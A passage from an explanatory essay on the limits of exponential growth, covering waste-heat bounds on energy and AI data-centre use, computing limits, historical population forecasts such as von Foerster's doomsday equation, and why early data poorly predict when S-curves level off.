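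At 2.3% growth, the speed of light ends the exponential phase at a radius of 130 light-years. The Milky Way is many thousands of light-years across, so this bound also rules out well-known extrapolations such as the one in the Scientific American piece, in which energy use reaches the output of the whole galaxy within 2,500 years.

C. R. McInnes described the same bound in 2002 and called it the light cage. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) gives McInnes's figures for 1% growth as a radius of 300 light-years, reached after 8,000 years. Nachtrieb and Smith get the same radius after only 4,360 years. The difference seems to come from the starting point. A sphere that starts at the size of the Earth and gains 1% in volume each year takes about 8,000 years to reach a radius of 300 light-years, but most of the early volume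 is empty space. Nachtrieb and Smith count energy instead, and the Sun alone supplies enough for the first 3,060 years.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) says McInnes thought that a civilisation hitting this limit would either collapse or agree to stop growing. The paper disputes the wider claim that unsustainable growth prevents civilisations from colonising the galaxy. The geometry does not require either outcome, because it excludes only growth by a constant percentage. A sphere expanding at the speed of light would still take in more new stars each year than the year before.

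### Testing the 67-year date

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that at 15% growth in energy use, the Earth would boil in 67 years, "well within a single human lifetime". Their arithmetic is nearly right, though they treat 15% as a continuous rate, and a 15% yearly increase would give about 72 years. But they wrongly apply the growth rate of computing to all human energy use, including heating, transport and steelmaking.

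Total energy use grows far more slowly. The International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that electricity demand rose by about 3% in 2025. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that electricity demand grew around 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand, so total demand rose by about 1.3%. At that rate, energy use would reach the boiling limit in about 770 years.

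The 15% growth rate is for a much smaller base than total energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith write that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but this is the figure for all data centres, including those that store files and stream video. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts their consumption at 415 terawatt-hours (TWh), or about 1.5 EJ. That is 1/424 of total energy use, and growth of 15% a year would take 40 years to increase it 424-fold. This moves the date from 67 years away to 107. Counting the heat that power stations lose when they generate the electricity would bring the date forward, but by less than five years if it doubled the base.

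Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, reports that the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, to 465 TWh. This implies about 155 TWh in 2025, a third of the total for all data centres. At 15% annual growth, starting from this smaller amount delays the date by only a few more years. But tripling in five years requires much faster growth, about 25% a year, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

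| Starting point | Yearly growth | Years until waste heat boils the planet |
|---|---|---|
| All human energy use | 1.3% | 770 |
| All human energy use | 15% | 67 |
| All data centres, 2024 | 15% | 107 |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 15% | 114 |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 25% | 78 |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 50% | 42 |

Correcting the base lengthens the time to the limit, but using AI's latest growth rate shortens it to less than the original 67 years. None of these figures is a sensible forecast for AI. At 50% growth a year, AI-focused data centres would use as much electricity by about 2038 as the whole world used in 2024. Shortages of power, chips and money would slow their growth long before their heat mattered to the climate.

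Nachtrieb and Smith accept that energy prices, better efficiency and a shortage of training data may slow AI down. They also run a simulation in which AI's energy demand grows at 15% a year and all other demand at 2%. Solar panels then cover the Earth's surface in about 2100, around 15 years later than their simple calculation suggests, which gives 60 years.

### Economic growth and the atoms in the galaxy

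Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* calculates that if the world economy grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it will be $3 \times 10^{70}$ times its present size. The Milky Way probably has fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. The economy would reach this point within about 250 years if it doubled every year, and within 20 if it doubled every month.

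The date depends little on the estimated number of atoms. In 8,200 years people could reach only the part of the galaxy within 8,200 light-years, but if that part holds a tenth of the galaxy's atoms, the date comes only 116 years sooner.

A more serious objection is that economic value is not made of atoms. One song or medical discovery can be worth more than another without containing more matter, and no law of physics limits the number of dollars per atom. In this respect, value is like the places in a family tree, which can outnumber all the people who ever lived.

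In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that this is possible. If people discovered an experience that the market valued at $10^{85}$ dollars, a single person having it would make the economy large enough. He adds that somebody who valued the experience that highly and was indifferent to risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in $10^{71}$ chance of having it.

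He also tries a more generous calculation. Suppose the best second of somebody's life were worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. Now suppose every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. By his figures, 2% growth would reach that level of value in 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later each of those years would have to be another 20 billion times better. (He uses $3 \times 10^8$ seconds in a year, ten times too many, but correcting this changes the date by little more than a century.)

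Karnofsky says he never meant the argument as a mathematical proof, and it isn't one. Continued growth in energy use would contradict known physics, but this argument relies only on a judgment about how much people could value anything. That judgment seems reasonable at $10^{70}$ times today's economy, but it gives no precise ceiling and is much weaker over a few centuries. The Scientific American piece argues instead that an economy with a constant energy supply must eventually stop growing because efficiency cannot improve forever. After 1,000 years of 2% growth with constant energy use, each joule would have to support 400 million times as much economic value as it does now. Whether that is possible also depends on how far value can be separated from physical goods.

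### The energy cost of computing

Physics limits how much computing a joule can do. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, one joule can erase at most $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) takes $10^{12}$ FLOP per joule as a realistic figure for AI hardware in 2026. The gap is a factor of 350 million, or 28 doublings.

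The actual room for growth is smaller, because one floating-point operation (FLOP) involves many operations on single bits. Sharma warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. If each FLOP erased 1,000 bits, 18 doublings would be left.

Data centres' energy use could double 23 times before reaching the boiling limit, and the efficiency of conventional computing could double 28 times. Since the amount of computing is energy use multiplied by efficiency, all conventional computing on Earth could double 51 times. If it doubled every two years, that growth would have to stop within about a century. Better software could still get more out of each operation.

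Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backward, could in principle use less energy. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) calls this approach highly promising for a civilisation that wants to last forever, but also reports an objection by physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that erasure cannot be reversible. A computer with finite memory that keeps taking in new information eventually has to erase something.

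*Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) calculates how much computing any civilisation could ever do. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant matter is moving permanently out of reach. If the acceleration continues as expected, machines sent out at nearly the speed of light could send home at most $3.5 \times 10^{67}$ joules. The acceleration also produces faint radiation, so a computer would have to use energy on cooling to stay below about $3 \times 10^{-30}$ kelvin. Dividing the available energy by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at that temperature gives a limit of $1.35 \times 10^{120}$ bits. Spreading the computers through space would not raise the limit, because they could process only about a sixth as much before losing contact with home.

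Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, cannot continue for more than 600 years. That figure matches 400 doublings of 18 months each, starting from a single bit. Counting instead from Sharma's estimate of the AI computing done in 2024 leaves about 450 years. The energy supply could not double every 18 months for nearly that long, because the region supplying it would have to expand faster than light once its radius passed 6.5 light-years. Most of the later doublings would have to come from running computers at ever lower temperatures. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", so it may fail long before physics requires it to.

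## How human population growth sped up and then slowed

World population grew faster and faster for centuries, then its growth slowed long before it neared any physical limit. Several people wrote formulas for this growth while it was happening, and enough time has passed to check them.

### Malthus's ratios and Darwin's elephants

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that a population with enough food doubles every 25 years, as the population of the United States was then doing. He thought farmers could at best add the same amount to the food supply every 25 years. In his example, a population of one billion would double nine times in 225 years, reaching 512 billion, while the food supply would grow only tenfold. In 2023, 225 years after the essay was published, the world had about 8 billion people.

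Malthus guessed that the food supply would grow by a fixed amount in each period, but his argument hardly depends on this, because any supply that grows more slowly than exponentially eventually falls behind a population that keeps doubling. Something must therefore stop the doubling. Malthus distinguished positive checks, such as famine and disease, which raise the death rate, from preventive checks, such as late marriage, which lower the birth rate. He also believed that checks were already at work almost everywhere, but he needed evidence about particular societies to support this, since comparing the growth of population and food shows only that some check must exist.

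Charles Darwin applied the same reasoning to animals and plants. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he used the example of the elephant, which he took to be the slowest breeder. He assumed that a pair breeds from age 30 to 90 and has six young in that time, and calculated that it would have fifteen million living descendants after five centuries. A reader of the *Athenaeum*, a London magazine, questioned the calculation in 1869, and Darwin redid it with help from his son George, a mathematician. In the 1872 edition, the elephants live to 100, and a pair has nearly nineteen million living descendants after 740 to 750 years.

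The corrected figure is easy to reproduce. Suppose each pair produces a new pair at ages 30, 60 and 90. The number of pairs born at each 30-year step is then the sum of the numbers born at the three steps before it:

$$b_n = b_{n-1} + b_{n-2} + b_{n-3}$$

This gives 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24 and so on. If the first pair is 30 years old at the start, about 72,000 elephants are alive after 500 years and 18.8 million after 750. Darwin's original number was some 200 times too high for its date, but correcting the error made the date only 250 years later and did not change his conclusion. He inferred that many of the young must die or fail to breed. He wrote that the causes that check the increase of each species were most obscure.

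### The logistic curve

In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst put such a check into an equation. He let the growth rate fall in a straight line as the population $x$ rises, from $r$ when $x$ is tiny to zero when $x$ reaches a ceiling $K$. The growth rate is then $r(1 - x/K)$, and multiplying it by the population gives the increase per unit of time:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)$$

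The easiest way to solve this is to follow $u = x/(K - x)$, the population divided by the room it has left. Differentiating $u$ and substituting the equation above gives $du/dt = ru$, so this ratio grows exponentially for ever, even though the population does not. Solving for $x$ gives the logistic curve:

$$x(t) = \frac{K}{1 + Ae^{-rt}}, \qquad A = \frac{K - x_0}{x_0}$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of a population too small for crowding to slow it, $K$ is the upper limit on the population, and $A$ is the room left for growth at the start, $K - x_0$, divided by the starting population $x_0$. A larger $A$ delays the slowdown. Growth is almost exactly exponential while the population is far below $K$. The population grows by the largest number of people per year at the inflection point, where $x = K/2$ and the gain is $rK/4$ a year. After that the curve flattens and approaches $K$ without passing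 it.

The equation treats $r$ and $K$ as constant, but both change in real populations, so a population can grow past its estimated maximum. Verhulst used Belgium's population in 1815, 1830 and 1845 to estimate a maximum of 6.6 million people. The country now has nearly 12 million.

Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, at Johns Hopkins University, arrived at the same curve in 1920 and applied it to the United States. They chose the version that passed through the census counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910. That gave a growth rate of 3.13% a year, an inflection point in April 1914 and a ceiling of 197 million people.

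| Census | Pearl and Reed's curve (millions) | Count (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107 | 106 |
| 1930 | 122 | 123 |
| 1940 | 136 | 132 |
| 1950 | 149 | 151 |
| 1960 | 159 | 179 |
| 1970 | 168 | 203 |

The curve appeared to fit very well for thirty years. Its value for 1950 is within 2% of the census count, though partly by luck, since the low birth rates of the 1930s and the postwar baby boom roughly cancelled out. The US population passed the supposed ceiling in the late 1960s and was 331 million in 2020. Ceilings estimated from such fits are often unreliable, because data from before growth slows provide little information about where it will level off.

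### The doomsday equation

Golosovsky notes in *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* that Verhulst's equation works fairly well for small communities but fails for the long-run growth of humanity. The percentage growth rate of world population did not fall as the population grew. Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) gives a population of half a billion in 1650, 1.13 billion in 1850 and 2.5 billion in 1950. The average doubling time was therefore about 170 years between 1650 and 1850, and about 87 years between 1850 and 1950.

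Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) proposed a formula for this acceleration in *Doomsday*. They accepted that crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles because the flies compete. But they argued that people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards. The mathematician Hart (2026) similarly writes in *News just in* that people have an advantage over bacteria because they can think.

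They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population $N$, as $a_0N^{1/k}$, which gives

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1 + 1/k}, \qquad N(t) = \frac{C}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

where $a_0$, $k$ and $C$ are constants and $t_0$ is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. To estimate the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1960, and left out any that seemed to be copied from one another. The best fit had $k = 0.990 \pm 0.009$, $C = (1.79 \pm 0.14) \times 10^{11}$ and $t_0 = 2026.87 \pm 5.50$. The typical gap between curve and data was 7%.

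Since $k$ is so close to 1, the formula is almost $N = C/(t_0 - t)$, a hyperbola. Its growth rate is $1/(t_0 - t)$, so the population grows by 2% a year 50 years before $t_0$ and by 10% a year 10 years before. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit before $t_0$ and the curve reaches infinity at that date, which an exponential curve never does. (The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but its formula gives 0.50.)

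The next table compares the two kinds of growth. Both populations start at 3 billion in 1960 with a growth rate of 1.5% a year. The exponential one keeps that rate, and the hyperbolic one reaches infinity at the start of 2027.

| Year | Exponential (billions) | Hyperbolic (billions) | Hyperbolic growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 3.7% |
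| 2010 | 6.3 | 11.8 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 7.3 | 28.7 | 14% |
| 2026 | 8.0 | 201 | 100% |

After twenty years the two columns differ by only 6%. The exponential column ends close to the real population of 2026, but only by coincidence, because the real growth rate rose above 2% and then fell below 1%.

Raising the maximum population delays the end of growth even less when growth is hyperbolic than when it is exponential. Under the 1960 formula, the world would have one person for every square metre of land about ten hours before doomsday. Making room for ten times as many people would let growth continue for about nine more hours.

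13 November was chosen partly as a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to the population biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but with an uncertainty of five and a half years either way.

According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backward, the formula gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his co-authors sided with the optimists of their day on food. They argued that technology had kept up with population for over a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more, so our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

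### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

In March 1961, *Science* printed letters from critics, including Robertson, Bond and colleagues (*Doomsday*, 1961), along with a reply from von Foerster and his co-authors. The argument went on for decades. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a further reply from 1962, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", a 1975 piece by James Serrin, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987.

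Demographers usually publish projections, which give the population that would follow from assumed birth and death rates, rather than forecasts, which claim what will happen. The title of the 1960 paper reads like a forecast, but the line beneath it makes the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and used the equation to draw attention to accelerating growth. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) also describes the paper as tongue-in-cheek; Rocha had discussed it with von Foerster.

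Whatever its purpose, the formula can be compared with the years in which world population reached each billion:

| World population | Year by the 1960 formula | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1965 | 1960 |
| 4 billion | 1980 | 1974 |
| 5 billion | 1990 | 1987 |
| 6 billion | 1996 | 1999 |
| 7 billion | 2000 | 2011 |
| 8 billion | 2004 | 2022 |

Umpleby's title was accurate, because the real population was still ahead of the formula. *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987) gives that day as 11 July 1987, when the formula gives only 4.7 billion. But the real population's lead had shrunk from six years at 4 billion to about two at 5 billion, and the formula overtook it in about 1994. That agrees with the historian Alan MacEachern, who told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993.

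The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

World population kept up with the formula long after its growth rate began to fall. The rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined, while the formula required it to keep rising. By 1994 the formula required about 3% a year, and the real rate was about half that. But the population had grown faster than the formula in the 1950s and 1960s, and the formula's total took decades to catch up. Anyone who compared only the totals with the curve in 1987 would have thought the trend was intact, although the growth rate had been falling for about twenty years.

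### Fitting the curve again

The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds that no single curve fits the whole period. Until about 3000 BCE growth was roughly exponential, with a doubling time of some 1,900 years. Then it slowly sped up, and Yakovenko describes this stage by changing one sign in Verhulst's equation:

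$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{N}{T}\left(1 + \frac{N}{N_B}\right)$$

When $N$ is far below the constant $N_B$, the growth rate is nearly constant at $1/T$ and the population grows exponentially. When $N$ is far above $N_B$, the growth rate is nearly proportional to $N$ and the population follows the hyperbola of 1960. The same equation fits 1700 to 2000, but with new constants that make growth about four times as fast at the changeover. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If the earlier curve had continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people.

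If the population $N$ grows hyperbolically, a graph of $1/N$ against time is a straight line, $1/N = (t_0 - t)/C$, that falls to zero at $t_0$. Yakovenko's line from 1700 to 2000 reaches zero in 2030, a few years after the original date. After 2000 the data points rise above the line, so the population is smaller than the hyperbola implies.

To describe the break, Yakovenko replaces the formula with one that cannot reach infinity:

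$$N(t) = \frac{C}{\sqrt{(t_0 - t)^2 + \tau^2}}$$

The constant $\tau$ has little effect far from $t_0$, where the curve is hyperbolic, but near $t_0$ it replaces the singularity with a peak. With $\tau = 32$ years, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062.

The refit is good evidence about the past, but the forecast is already failing. The population has passed the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion four years early. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's, but they had reached 8.06 billion in 2023 and would also have passed the maximum by now if they kept rising by about 70 million a year. The predicted decline after 2030 is also hard to believe. It averages about 1.1% a year, but only about 0.8% of the world's people die each year, so at present death rates the population would not fall that fast even if births stopped completely.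 The forecast includes such a fast decline because the formula makes the population fall as fast as it rose.

Yakovenko's formula also puts the peak growth rate in about 1998, some thirty years after the actual peak. He suggests that growth could not accelerate any further once its timescale had shrunk to the length of a human life. That may be a reason to expect hyperbolic growth to end around this time, but it does not explain why the growth rate began falling in the 1960s.

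### Smaller families

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. This was the last stage of what demographers call the demographic transition. In a poor agricultural society, birth and death rates are both high and nearly equal. Better food, sanitation and medicine then lower the death rate while families stay large, so the population grows quickly. Later the birth rate falls too, and growth slows or stops. The transition began in Europe and reached most other countries in the twentieth century, when death rates fell much faster than they had in Europe. The world's population therefore grew fastest in the decades after 1945.

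In the early 1960s women had about five children each on average. Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying, but a UN forecast suggests* (2026) reports that they now have about one fewer than in 1990, or a little more than two. Demographers usually cite causes including lower child mortality, schooling and paid work for women, city life and contraception, though they disagree about how much each contributed. They don't usually cite famine or overcrowding, because death rates kept falling as growth slowed. Growth slowed through what Malthus called the preventive check, a reduction in births, though largely by means of birth control, which he considered a vice.

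Moffett (1994) explains in *Population question revisited* that the population kept rising after its growth rate dropped because poor countries had such a large share of young people. Even if a large generation has small families, its births can outnumber the deaths in its grandparents' much smaller generation.

Keyfitz (1977), a demographer at Harvard, described two opposite expectations in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, when world population was passing 4 billion and its growth was starting to slow. At the growth rate of the time, population would double twice by 2050, to about 15 billion. Other people thought it had already reached its ceiling and that shortages, above all of food, would prevent any further rise. Population has since doubled once, without those shortages, and it cannot double again by 2050.

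Most forecasters now expect world population to peak this century, but they disagree widely about how high the peak will be and when it will come. The UN expects 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. According to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056 and think world fertility may have fallen below the replacement level in 2026 for the first time in history. Bradshaw and his co-authors (2026) fitted a logistic-type model to the period of slowing growth and got a higher peak than either.

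| Forecast | Highest population (billions) | When |
|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko | 8.2 | 2030 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 9 | 2056 |
| United Nations | 10.3 | mid-2080s |
| Bradshaw | 11.7 to 12.4 | 2067 to 2076 |

In 1997 the demographer Wolfgang Lutz told Discover that world population, then 5.8 billion, would probably never double again. All but the last of these forecasts agree.

Bradshaw and his co-authors also estimate, from the earlier period of accelerating growth, that the Earth might be able to sustain only 2.5 billion people. Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026) quotes Bradshaw as saying that the planet cannot support even today's demand without major changes. The estimate is of a population that could last, not a maximum, since the world passed 2.5 billion in about 1950. This limit played no visible part in the slowdown.

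Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation, but the paper does discuss smaller families. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted society to set up a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population steady by reducing the average family to just over two children. They mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one proposal and expected the task to be extraordinarily difficult. Some governments intervened, most forcefully China's with its one-child policy, but families also shrank in Brazil, which had no such policy, and in most other countries. The average family is now close to the size the paper recommended.

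Anyone could have shown in 1960 that the doomsday curve would fail before its date. Suppose that people had 80 babies a year per 1,000 population, the very high birth rate that the Population Reference Bureau assumes for prehistory, and that nobody ever died. The population would grow by 8% a year, but the curve requires faster growth than that from 2014 onward. Hyperbolic growth therefore had to stop by 2014 at the latest. The real population fell behind the curve about twenty years earlier, when there were only about 25 births a year per 1,000 people. This happened because couples were choosing to have smaller families, which the proof does not consider.

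## Why early data do not show when growth will slow

On Verhulst's logistic curve, the growth rate is only 1% below its starting value when a quantity reaches 1% of its ceiling, and 10% below when it reaches 10%. A quantity that starts out growing at 40% a year therefore still grows at 39.6% at the first point and 36% at the second.

The size of the quantity gives no earlier warning. If $E$ is the value that unchecked exponential growth would have produced by now, the logistic value is

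$$x = \frac{E}{1 + E/K}$$

which is smaller than $E$ by exactly the fraction $x/K$. Somebody whose measurements are accurate to within 10% therefore can't see the slowdown until the quantity has passed a tenth of its ceiling. From there it needs only 3.2 of its original doubling times to reach the inflection point. For something that doubles every six months, that is 19 months.

### One set of data, two ceilings

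In practice the task is harder, because the starting growth rate also has to be estimated from the same data. Suppose a quantity $x$ starts at about 10 and roughly doubles every year, and someone measures it for six years with errors of up to 7.5%. The table compares two logistic curves, with ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000,000. For a fixed ceiling $K$, $\ln(x/(K-x))$ should rise in a straight line over time, so an ordinary linear regression on the seven measurements gives the best starting value and growth rate for each curve.

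| Year | Measured | Ceiling 10,000 | Ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 37 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 84 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 152 | 160 | 159 |
| 5 | 335 | 317 | 316 |
| 6 | 610 | 618 | 628 |
| 8 | | 2,100 | 2,490 |
| 10 | | 5,180 | 9,790 |
| 15 | | 9,720 | 236,000 |
| 20 | | 9,990 | 907,000 |

Both curves typically miss the measurements by about 5%, so the data give no reason to prefer either. The lower curve slows earlier, but this is offset by its starting yearly growth of 101% instead of 99%, a difference far too small to detect here. By year 20 the forecasts differ by a factor of about 90.

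The two inflection points, at about year 10 and year 17, are closer together than the forecasts because a hundredfold higher ceiling adds fewer than seven doublings. Measurements in year 8 would begin to distinguish the curves. But even if the quantity followed the upper curve, its ceiling could still be 100 million as easily as 1 million.

### Ceilings estimated too early

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that an S-curve combines growth with damping that eventually stops it, and that early data contain a lot of information about the growth but very little about the damping. The logistic equation assumes that damping increases in proportion to the quantity from the beginning, so in principle a few perfect early measurements would be enough to calculate the ceiling. Real processes need not work that way. In one of the paper's examples, growth is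 exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, when the growth rate starts to fall. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point would not reveal the ceiling.

Something similar can happen when the first people to catch a disease or buy a product differ from the rest. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population with a small group and a large one that differed in immunity and incubation period. The case counts were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

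Even when a curve is known to be logistic, early data can fail to show its ceiling. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, generated 16 noisy points from the part of a logistic curve below 12% of its ceiling and used standard software to estimate that ceiling. The software found no solution, and it failed again with points up to the midpoint. With points up to 88% of the ceiling, repeated trials gave estimates between 0.83 and 1.70 times the true value, and with points up to 95% they gave 0.90 to 1.18. A reader who tried another method with 10,000 early points could estimate the growth rate to within about 10%, but still could not estimate the ceiling.

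Cook's test is hard because the noise was 5% of the ceiling at every point. The earliest points, at less than 1% of the ceiling, were therefore almost entirely noise. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* gives a more encouraging result from about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the uncertainty in the ceiling is below 20%, with 90% confidence. But covering half the curve requires data up to the inflection point, and by then absolute growth has stopped speeding up.

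Early estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, this happens because fitting programs make an S-curve flatten as soon as their constraints permit. *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (Van Den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) examined the adoption of twelve innovations and found that when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated final number rose by about 5%. The same upward drift appeared in simulations where the model was correct, and under realistic conditions the estimate could be 20% too low. More flexible models made the drift worse. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, finds that the bias can persist after 30% of the curve is visible.

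Sandberg and colleagues describe two symptoms. The estimated inflection point tends to fall close to the present, and the estimated ceiling tends to be about twice the present value. Pearl and Reed's curve for the United States had both, with an inflection point four years after the last census they used and a ceiling just over twice the population at that census. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such an estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound on the true one, unless there is reason to think damping is already strong while the quantity is small.

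This error can persist for decades, as it has in forecasts of oil production. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent world peak ever since, many by fitting curves, and in 2021 Sandberg and colleagues noted that these forecasts had failed fairly consistently, although production must eventually peak because oil is finite. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the error took only months to show. A paper published in July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

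Predicting when growth will slow is much easier if the ceiling is known from some other source. For example, an epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and a country can't have more than 100% of households connected to electricity. Even then, the date of the slowdown depends on the shape of the curve. Wagenvoort compared 120 historical cases of technologies spreading and found that their curves are systematically asymmetric, so the inflection point need not be at half the ceiling, where it is on a logistic curve.

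### New S-curves on top of old ones

An estimated ceiling can be correct for one technology and still give a bad forecast if another technology takes over. Suppose that each technology follows the same S-curve, $L(t)$, except that it arrives $T$ years after the previous one and has a ceiling $m$ times as high. The total is

$$f(t) = \dots + L(t) + m\,L(t - T) + m^2 L(t - 2T) + \dots$$

Moving forward by $T$ years turns each term into $m$ times the term before it, so $f(t + T) = m f(t)$. The total multiplies by $m$ every $T$ years, although every technology in it levels off. If each one has four times the ceiling of the last and they arrive ten years apart, the total doubles every five years on average. (For the sum to be finite, each technology must at first grow faster than the total does.)

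Extrapolating exponential growth assumes that new technologies will always arrive in time to sustain it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the airspeed record as an example of a series of advances that ended. The first official record, in 1906, was 41 km/h. Propeller aircraft raised it past 700 km/h, jets took over in the 1940s, and in July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h. That is an 85-fold increase in 70 years, or a doubling every 11 years. At that pace the record would have reached about 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit, by around 2009, but the 1976 record still stands.

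Alexander says the trend ended because ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h and nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop anything better. The lack of demand probably mattered more. Ramjets can go faster than that, and the rocket-powered X-15 had already flown at more than 7,200 km/h in 1967, though it doesn't count for the record because a bomber carried it into the air. An engineer who calculated the limit for propellers in 1940 would have predicted the end of the trend far too soon. Someone who extended the whole curve in 1976 would have predicted growth that didn't happen, and could not have foreseen the slowdown from physics alone.

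### Slowdowns that forecasters expected too soon

Alexander wrote the essay against people who dismiss forecasts of powerful AI with the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (S-curves). He agrees with the slogan, but objects that forecasters keep predicting that growth will start to slow right when they make their forecasts.

One of his examples is solar power. For years the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (misnamed the "World Energy Organization" in the essay) projected that new solar installations would level off soon after the latest data, but they kept growing. If yearly installations stay constant, total capacity is at its inflection point, so the projections repeatedly placed that point too early, as the fitting programs did. The agency calls its projections scenarios, and the main ones show what would follow from a given set of policies, but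 that explains a single low projection better than a long run of them.

Wagenvoort's thesis, which corrects for the bias toward low ceilings, supports Alexander on solar power. Its median forecast for 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours of solar energy a year, more than in nearly all the scenarios in the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But the 90% range runs from 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours, a 36-fold spread, even though solar power is one of the best-documented growth trends and the method was designed for such forecasts.

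Alexander also cites the UN's projections for countries with falling birth rates, which kept showing the decline levelling off while the real rates kept falling. He notes that the decline may have ended in South Korea in 2025, but not yet in Chile or Colombia. This example fits his argument less well, because the UN's forecasters did use a model, as he asks, and were still wrong. Their model assumed that very low fertility would partly recover, as it had in several European countries. His remaining example is a Wharton team's S-curve for measured AI capability, apparently the one in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026).

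He concludes that anyone who says AI progress will stop short of some level should explain what drives the trend and when those drivers will run out, as an epidemiologist can from a disease's rate of spread and the number of people still susceptible. If they instead treat the trend as a black box, they should start from a neutral default for how long it will last. He proposes Lindy's law, the idea that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has.

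### The Lindy rule

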